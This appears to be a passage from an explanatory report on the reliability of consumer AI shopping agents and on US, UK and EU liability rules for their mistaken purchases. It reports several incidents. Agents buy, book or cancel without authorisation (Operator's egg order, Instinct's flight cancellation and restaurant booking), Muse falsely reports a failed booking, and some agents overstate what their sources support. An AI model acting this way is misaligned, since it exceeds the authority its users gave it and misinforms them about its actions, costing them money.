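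An audit found faults in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some remain unsolvable and that the method of combining scores inflates some models' results. The simulated customers are another weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that they behave differently from people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks.

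### Newer tests with repeated attempts

The leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline and retail tasks, and of the telephone support tasks that Sierra added later. Sierra therefore made a harder benchmark, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which the agent has to find the right procedure, and sometimes the right tool, in a collection of documents. Sierra reports that the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. Even when models were given the relevant documents directly, the highest completion rate was about 40%. These figures are from the benchmark's launch, and newer models have come out since.

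Upset customers make the work even harder. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) simulates customers with emotions across ten kinds of business. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had an average pass^3 of 32.2%, with 26% for restaurants and 38% for banks.

The newest test to repeat tasks, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a private person's errands. It derives 100 everyday tasks from more than 10 million requests that users of AI assistants had agreed to share. Each task puts the agent in a simulated workspace with emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, some of them out of date. The researchers tested 12 models in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions). They ran each task three times at every setting, for a total of 53,100 attempts.

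GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%, so on about 26% of tasks it passed some attempts and failed others. The better of Meta's two Muse Wonder models passed 47.4% of attempts, but the researchers did not run it in Muse's own harness, so this isn't a score for the Muse product.

| Test | Model | One attempt | All of k attempts | If all tasks were equally hard |
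|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (k = 8) | 2% |
| τ-Knowledge, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| ShellBench, November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% (k = 3) | 24% |

The last column shows what the average alone would predict. The agents did far better than that in every case because their successes were concentrated in certain tasks. An earlier success therefore makes another success on the same task more likely. If Astra has just completed a ShellBench task, the chance that it will also succeed at the next two attempts is about 78% (48.8 ÷ 62.5), twice what its average would suggest. An earlier success may be a weaker guide on a live grocery site, because the site can change between attempts, while ShellBench's files stay the same.

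ShellBench's grading is stricter than many users' would be, because an attempt fails if it misses any one of several criteria. In a task about choosing a restaurant for a dinner party, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right place, but only 152 passed. Most of the others failed only because they didn't name the files behind the recommendation, which wouldn't have affected the dinner. But in a task about reconciling freight bills, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

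The researchers also graded safety, for example whether the agent kept private information out of a reply. Astra failed a safety criterion in 9.4% of its runs, the lowest rate of any model. Across all models, about one in ten attempts that got everything else right still failed on safety. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an AI judge did most of the grading, and people who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures. Some answers also failed only because they didn't mention a subject, such as who would collect a child from school.

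### Whether reliability kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from the success rate. The researchers, all at Princeton University, cite Operator's egg purchase as one of the incidents behind the work. They split reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by similar steps and at a similar cost.
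- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or the data arrives in another format.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which the audit had found no errors. The researchers ran every task five times, wrote five rewordings of each request, and in a separate trial injected tool failures with a probability of 20%.

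Reliability improved only slightly in those two years, although the models became much more accurate. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. The models got better at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy. The newest ones broke the airline's rules far less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

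How much this should worry a user depends on how consistency is defined. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from 20% to 80% on a task keeps the same score of 0.36, even though it has become much more reliable for its users, with its chance of five successes in a row rising from 0.03% to 33%.

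The researchers deliberately chose this definition to keep reliability separate from ability, and they acknowledge that other choices are possible. But the definition partly accounts for the gap between accuracy and reliability. Two of the three robustness measures were also close to their maximum for most models, so the overall score had limited room to rise. These objections don't undermine the simpler finding that agents that can do a task often don't do it every time. ShellBench found the same with newer models in November.

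The tool-failure trial would reproduce Muse's hotel problem only if the order had gone through before the error appeared.

### Purchases and bookings on live websites

None of the tests described so far uses a real shop. Online-Mind2Web, an early test on real websites, has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The paper that introduced it, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), used human judges and found that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. The agents had particular trouble with numbers and dates, and relied too much on keyword searches.

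*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later evaluations on Online Mind2Web tasks. The best score was 42.3%, with GPT-5, and the same model scored 32.0% in a different harness. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard has stopped adding new models, so the 42.3% dates from 2025 and does not measure today's agents. Zhang and colleagues classify the tasks as read-only, so the scores also do not show how well agents place orders or make bookings, which consumer agents have to do.

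ClawBench, their own benchmark, was meant to fill that gap. It has 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. The difficulty is to test an agent on a real shop without really buying anything, and the researchers solved it like this:

1. A person completes the task and identifies the request that would place the order or submit the form.
2. The agent does the task on the real site, with its real pages, login procedures and anti-bot checks.
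3. **When the agent sends the final request, software in the browser records it and blocks it.**
4. An AI judge compares the agent's run and the blocked request with the person's, and passes or fails the run.

The judge agreed with human reviewers in 93% of cases for one model and 85% for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Each category has few tasks, so the best travel score, 30.8%, is weak evidence of how well the models book flights.

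Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but didn't submit. Zhang and colleagues call this hesitation and count it as a failure, since the user wanted the order placed. But OpenAI wanted Operator to stop before paying and ask the user for approval. Under this grading, an agent that does so could score lower than one that buys without asking.

A second version of the ClawBench benchmark, with 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms, separates failing to submit from submitting the wrong thing. In May 2026 the top entry on its leaderboard sent the right type of final request in 63 tasks (48.5%), but the contents were also right in only 24 (18.5%). The other 39 requests would have been orders, bookings or forms with an error, such as a wrong delivery address. For a user, these are worse than the 67 tasks in which the agent never got that far. An AI judge assessed the contents and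 may have been too strict, but even half as many errors would be a lot.

Today's agents would very probably score higher than those in the ClawBench paper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already newer than any model in the paper. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

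Two benchmarks from November 2026 give more recent figures for parts of what these agents do. *EverydayBench* (2026) has 77 tasks on the live web, and the best of 23 combinations of model and software completed 54.5% of them. The benchmark sets the criteria for success in advance but accepts any answer that meets them. Agents lost more points on research than on anything else. The strongest agents most often lost points by making claims that the web page they cited did not fully support. An agent that misreports a cancellation policy in this way could cause its user to lose a flight, even if it clicks nothing wrong.

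Visa (2026) tested 22 models on 15 shopping challenges, such as choosing a television or a laptop. The model has to find out what the customer needs by talking to them, and it should decline to buy if nothing fits. It must also learn enough to justify its choice, so a lucky guess doesn't count. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst model to 82.2% for the best. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest.

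Visa's best and worst scores correspond exactly to 37 and 13 successes out of 45, which suggests three attempts at each challenge. If so, the best model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, and the range would be wider if the model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a challenge. The ranking of the top few models may therefore be mostly luck. Visa's test also focuses on choosing the product, but an agent that chooses the right television can still make other errors, such as ordering two.

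| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | What the agent must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 2025 | 300 | Find things on live sites | 42.3% |
| ClawBench | April 2026 | 153 | Reach and submit the right order or form on live sites | 33.3% |
| ClawBench, second version | May 2026 | 130 | The same, on newer tasks | 18.5% |
| EverydayBench | November 2026 | 77 | Produce a satisfactory result from the live web | 54.5% |
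| Visa | November 2026 | 15 | Work out what a shopper needs and choose | 82.2% |

The scores in the table don't form a trend, because the tasks and grading differ so much. The ClawBench tasks are closest to what Muse and Instinct offer to do, and the two ClawBench results are also the oldest from 2026.

### What the scores leave out

ClawBench blocks every final request, so its agents never face problems that come afterward, such as a frozen payment page or a lost confirmation. Muse's double booking could not have happened there. The researchers also excluded tasks that needed a code sent to a phone, an identity check or a real payment that they couldn't safely intercept. These are common obstacles for a consumer agent.

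A grader can check much more in a simulated shop, where it can inspect the whole database, than on a live site, where it can inspect only what the agent's browser shows and sends. In AppWorld, a set of nine simulated everyday apps mentioned by Koc and colleagues, automatic tests also fail an agent for changes that nobody requested.

Live sites also change. Products sell out and shops move buttons, so a task that was possible in April may be impossible in November. This makes scores from different months hard to compare and pass^k hard to measure. If an agent books a table on the first attempt and fails on the third, the table may no longer be available. Zhang and colleagues add that the expense of live runs limited how often they could repeat them. As a result, the best evidence on consistency comes from simulations, and the tests on real shops mostly report a single average.

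Benchmarks treat blocked access in different ways. ClawBench generally counts a run as failed if an anti-bot page stops it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of how well agents serve different kinds of users, dropped 12 live-web tasks because the site refused automated visitors or didn't load. Dropping them is reasonable for comparing models, but a user whose shop blocks agents still needs the errand done. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites don't separate the agent's limitations from the site's restrictions. It proposes keeping the task the same and comparing shops instead.

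ClawBench also starts every task with a fresh browser profile, which may look more suspicious to a website than a browser its owner has used for years. An agent such as Comet, which runs in the user's own browser, might get past more of these checks. The score could therefore understate how often such an agent would complete orders, including wrong ones.

No score in the tables is reduced for trouble the agent causes other people. Sonnet 4.6's longest failed run took 354 browser actions, and an agent that needed that many to book a table would get the same score as one that needed 30. A benchmark could report page loads per completed task, which would give Resy and the shops some idea of how much traffic to expect. It could also measure how long the agent kept goods on hold.

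The benchmarks' largest omission is the cost of each error. Suppose one agent completes 90% of its errands, and when it fails, it stops and tells its user, who loses five minutes worth $2.50. Another completes 95%, but half of its failures are wrong hotel bookings that cost $400 each. The first agent's failures cost an average of 25 cents per errand, and the second agent's cost about $10. Any leaderboard that ranks agents by success rate would still place the second agent above the first.

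Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity and keep safety out of their overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. They weight a minor violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a serious one at 1, so a serious violation counts four times as much as a minor one. The financial range is far wider, since the $414 hotel stay that Muse booked twice cost 138 times as much as the $3 priority fee that Operator added to the egg order.

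## Who pays for an agent's mistake

Under current US payment rules, a user who lets an agent spend their money will usually have to pay for its mistakes. The rules protect people well against thieves but poorly against helpers they trusted with a card, and an agent looks more like a helper. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a consumer agent's mistakes.

### Debit cards and bank accounts

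Regulation E, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The regulation limits the consumer's loss from such a transfer, for example to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days.

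The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if, for example, a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority they were given.

The regulation's definition of a "person" includes companies but doesn't mention software. A bank could therefore make the user pay either by treating the agent as the user's tool, so that the user made the transfer, or by treating the agent's maker as the person to whom the user gave access.

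A user's best argument is that they never gave the agent access to their money. Fowler, for instance, logged in to Instacart only so that Operator could search. It is unsettled whether logging an agent in to a shop counts as giving it access to the account behind a card saved there.

After one bad purchase, a user should notify the bank as well as disconnect the agent, because under the regulation their liability for later transfers ends only when they notify the bank.

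Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors, but a bank that sends exactly the amount the agent entered has probably not made one. The user can at least ask the bank for documents or an explanation. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* lists such requests among those a bank must handle under its error procedures.

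### Credit cards

Regulation Z covers credit cards. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit falls to zero when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the card details. But as under Regulation E, a cardholder who lets someone make purchases is liable even if that person exceeds the permission given. For an online order, the user therefore owes either nothing or the full price, depending on whether the agent had authority to use the card.

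Authority can be actual, implied or apparent, and state law decides whether it exists. Apparent authority depends on what the shop could reasonably believe from the cardholder's own conduct. Operator had no actual authority to buy eggs, since Fowler had asked it only to find them. But Instacart saw his account, his saved card and his address, and could argue that these gave Operator apparent authority.

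An investigation by the card company might not help him. The CFPB suggests comparing a disputed purchase with the customer's past purchases, checking whether it went to their home and seeing whether they normally shop there. These checks work well for detecting a thief, but an agent's mistaken order could easily pass all of them.

Customers can also dispute billing errors, which include charges for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. Delivering the wrong quantity counts as an error, but the shop will compare the delivery with the order it received. If the user wanted one television and the agent ordered two, a shop that delivers two has delivered as agreed.

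The dispute procedure still gives credit card users a practical advantage. They have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to send a written notice, and can then withhold the disputed amount. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. With a debit card, the money has already left the account, although the bank must usually return it provisionally if its investigation takes more than ten business days.

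Regulation Z also lets cardholders take most claims against a merchant to the card company. They must first try to settle with the merchant, the purchase must exceed $50, and it must generally have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of home. This helps only if the merchant has done something wrong, and it often hasn't when an agent makes the mistake.

### Contracts made by software

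The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, covers whether an agent's order binds its user. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Massachusetts version (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The Act's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

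Section 10 of the Act lets individuals avoid being bound by some mistaken orders. They must have made the error while dealing with the other side's software, and that software must have given them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from what they received.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets this section as letting users avoid purchases that their agents make without giving them a chance to correct errors. That interpretation is probably too generous, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual" and the official commentary leaves a program's own errors to the ordinary law of mistake. Even if it is right, a shop could argue that its "review your order" page gave the buyer a chance to correct the order, although only the agent saw the page.

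The ordinary law of mistake is demanding. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) lists four conditions for getting out of a contract because of one side's mistake:

- The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
- It had a material effect that hurt the mistaken party.
- The mistaken party did not bear the risk of the mistake.
- The other party knew or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning extremely one-sided or unjust.

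An ordinary shop has no reason to suspect that an order for eggs is a mistake. It may also argue that someone who sends an agent shopping accepts the risk of errors.

None of these texts was written with today's agents in mind. The two payment regulations use relatives and co-workers as examples. The drafters of the 1999 Act mainly pictured programs that stay within preset limits. They foresaw software that might learn from experience, but left the courts to decide how to treat it.

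### The cancelled flight

The payment rules offer little help to the user who asked Instinct for the cancellation terms and had their flight cancelled, because they had authorised the original fare. If they complained to the card company that the airline never provided the flight, the airline could show that the cancellation came from their own account. If the airline charged a separate cancellation fee, the user could dispute it as unauthorised, since they had asked only for information.

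The user could invoke the law of mistake against the airline, but the airline had little reason to doubt an ordinary cancellation. It's also uncertain how well rules about entering contracts apply to undoing a cancellation. Phoning the airline at once would probably help more than any legal argument, because the seat may still be free.

The user's strongest claim is against Instinct, because their written request should show what they wanted. The loss would be any money the airline kept, plus any extra cost of a replacement ticket. A human travel agent who made this mistake would normally have to compensate the client. Whether an agent's maker owes its users the same duty is unsettled, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes a growing debate about it.

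### The second hotel room

If the hotel had refused to cancel, the journalist whose stay Muse booked twice would have had a better case against it. Two bookings for the same guest and dates, made close together, could give a hotel reason to suspect a mistake. But the hotel might answer that families often need two rooms.

His claim against the card company would depend on what the hotel had charged for. Charging twice for one booking would be a straightforward error. But if the hotel had held two rooms, the second charge would match a second order. The card company could then argue that he had let Muse book a hotel and Muse had exceeded his instructions, a situation in which the cardholder is liable.

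His position would be even worse if he had approved another attempt after Muse told him that the first had failed, because he would have authorised both payments. His complaint would then be against Meta for Muse's false report. State laws against deceptive business practices might apply, but it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's invented statement as a deceptive practice by the company.

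### The $200 restaurant fee

The man charged $200 for a table that Instinct booked without his authorisation may have the best case against a card company. He got no dinner, so he received no obvious benefit. If the charge was on a credit card and he had never asked Instinct to book anything, he could argue that the agent had no authority and that he owes nothing. If he had asked for a table and Instinct ignored his conditions, the agent exceeded its authority and he probably owes the full $200.

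The restaurant would reply that it received a normal booking in his name, with his card and an acceptance of its terms. A court would then have to decide whether giving an agent those details creates apparent authority. Nobody is likely to sue over $200, so in practice who bears the loss will depend on the card company's policy and on whether the restaurant or Instinct volunteers a refund.

### What the makers promise

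Agent makers commonly disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts the entire risk on the user, and a company can't use its terms to remove Section 10's right to correct errors.

Some terms also limit how much a user can recover. OpenAI's US terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 for a $408 hotel room, while a Pro subscriber who had paid $200 a month for a year could in principle recover up to $2,400.

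No maker appears to have set up a general fund to repay users for its agent's errors. The protections on Link and on the cards in ChatGPT Wallet may help if a shop fails to deliver, but a user whose agent ordered the wrong thing still faces the question of whether the agent had authority to place that order.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses the money when the agent makes a leveraged bet instead. He writes that nobody currently has to repay the user. This is slightly overstated, because the agent's maker could be liable under ordinary contract law, but it is fair to say that most small losses will go unrepaid. The researchers he cites propose an "Agentic Risk Standard" to cover losses that agents cause.

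### What the card networks cover

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own chargeback rules, which can be more generous than the law, but the networks have not settled who pays for an agent's mistake. Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. These controls can prevent or limit a loss, but they don't determine who pays for a mistaken order within the limit.

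On April 14, 2026, American Express announced software for developers of shopping agents and protection against mistaken purchases by agents registered with the company (Fortune, 2026). Gebb, an American Express executive, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that nobody had worked out what to do when only the agent was at fault. He said the company would credit the customer and also protect the merchant, provided the agent was registered and had passed on what the customer wanted.

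Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only card provider offering protection against an agent's mistakes. But American Express' own page, *The next generation of commerce*, says the company will offer the protection "in the future" to eligible customers and that a list of registered agents is coming soon. Before relying on the protection, cardholders would need to confirm that it has started and covers their agent.

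The scheme probably wouldn't have covered the cancelled flight, because the loss didn't come from a new charge. An agent that just fills in a shop's web page may not send American Express any record of the customer's request, and without that record its mistakes wouldn't qualify either.

Covering agents' mistakes could be expensive. If one agent purchase in 200 were wrong and impossible to return, a rate invented here for illustration, repaying customers would cost 50 cents for every $100 spent. Merchants typically pay $2 to $3 in card fees on that amount, and those fees have to cover many other costs. This suggests why a card company would want to know which agents it is insuring.

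### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a set of technical rules for recording what a user authorised. It uses "mandates", digital records that carry a signature. In the version Google published in September 2025, a purchase with the user present works roughly like this:

1. The user asks for something, and the agent records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The shop prepares a cart with the items and the price, and signs it.
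3. **The user approves that exact cart**, and their device signs a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

A user who won't be present for the purchase signs the intent mandate in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. The agent may then buy anything that fits the mandate.

This should make some disputes much easier to resolve. If Fowler's purchase had required a cart mandate, Operator would have had to show him the eggs and the price first. Records also protect merchants from customers who regret a purchase and falsely blame the agent.

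A record of what the user authorized is only evidence, and deciding who pays still requires a rule. Suppose a user signs a request for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a non-returnable pair in the wrong size. If the request didn't mention size, the record shows that the purchase was within the request's limits. If a user signs a request for two hotel rooms without noticing the number, the record is good evidence against the user.

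Even with a complete record showing that the agent broke its instructions, the user may still have to pay for the mistake. Under Regulations E and Z, proof that the agent exceeded its authority could establish the bank's case as well as the user's. That proof would be far more useful under a rule like American Express's, which compensates customers when an agent exceeds its authority.

The companies involved can also hold records that aren't linked to each other. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The shop has a valid order, the agent's maker has the instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction. The agent may also hold an access token, a digital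 pass that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop accepts the token without seeing that day's instruction.

Luitel wants a verifiable link between the user, the agent and the task, with limits for each task and a check before every action. Luitel's proposal would also require companies to connect their records and make later changes to them detectable. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. The bill would also direct the federal standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

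### Banks, regulators and consumer advocates

Banks mostly treat an agent's purchase as the customer's own. In the autumn of 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others advised consumers to be careful about the permissions they give agents. According to KSL, the banks say customers may have to pay if they authorised an agent to buy things and it misunderstood them. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, called this "the new refund trap" in Kiplinger.

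Banks have a reasonable argument against paying for an agent's mistake, because they didn't build the agent and can't see its instructions. Their fraud and identity controls also weren't designed for software acting as the customer, according to two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

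A panel discussed the same problem in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, and that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

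That is probably the best rule for clear cases such as the eggs and the cancelled flight. The maker can improve the model, add approval checks that run outside it, and spread the remaining losses over millions of users. An individual user can do none of these. The maker would also have a financial reason to find out how often its agent oversteps.

The rule would work less well when the user's instruction is vague. Robb's "Allow Always" could mean several things, and a maker that always paid would be insuring users against their own carelessness. It would probably respond by raising prices or asking for approval more often. A maker could instead pay whenever it can't show that the user specifically approved the action, which would also give it a reason to write clearer prompts.

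Merchants mainly want to be paid for orders they filled correctly, and a chargeback can leave them without either the goods or the money. American Express's scheme offers them that payment, which gives them a better reason to accept registered agents than a promise that agents rarely make mistakes.

Regulators have so far spoken mostly in general terms. Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's financial regulator, wants to maintain long-standing consumer protections as people adopt AI (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). In December, regulators were reportedly looking at banks' liability policies for agents and whether lenders were treating customers unfairly (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

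Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, has proposed a standard for AI systems that manage people's money. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* argues that such a system should manage the money in the user's interest, and that testing against a standard would show which companies build theirs that way. The standard could help people choose an agent, but it can't make a bank or the agent's maker repay them.

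### Britain and the European Union

Under British and EU payment law, liability also depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way they had agreed with their bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Customers may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused their card or login, or more if the customer was grossly negligent. The EU's equivalent limit is €50.

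These laws don't specify whether a customer has consented to a payment that their agent made by mistake. A bank could argue that the customer consented by setting up the agent, or that sharing a password with it was negligent. The customer could answer that they consented to pay for one hotel room, not two.

English contract law is unsettled too. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, an analysis by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that an AI agent may do things that no human anticipated or authorised. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, acknowledged in 2021 that truly autonomous systems raise questions about whose intention a contract expresses.

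Shoppers in Britain and the EU can generally return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, whoever made the mistake, whereas US federal law gives online shoppers no general right of this kind. If an agent orders the wrong keyboard from a shop, a user with this right can send it back and may lose only the return postage. But the right doesn't cover flights, or hotel and restaurant bookings for specific dates, so it wouldn't help with any of the three errors. It also excludes food that spoils quickly, which probably rules out the eggs.

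New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a wasted air fare. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.
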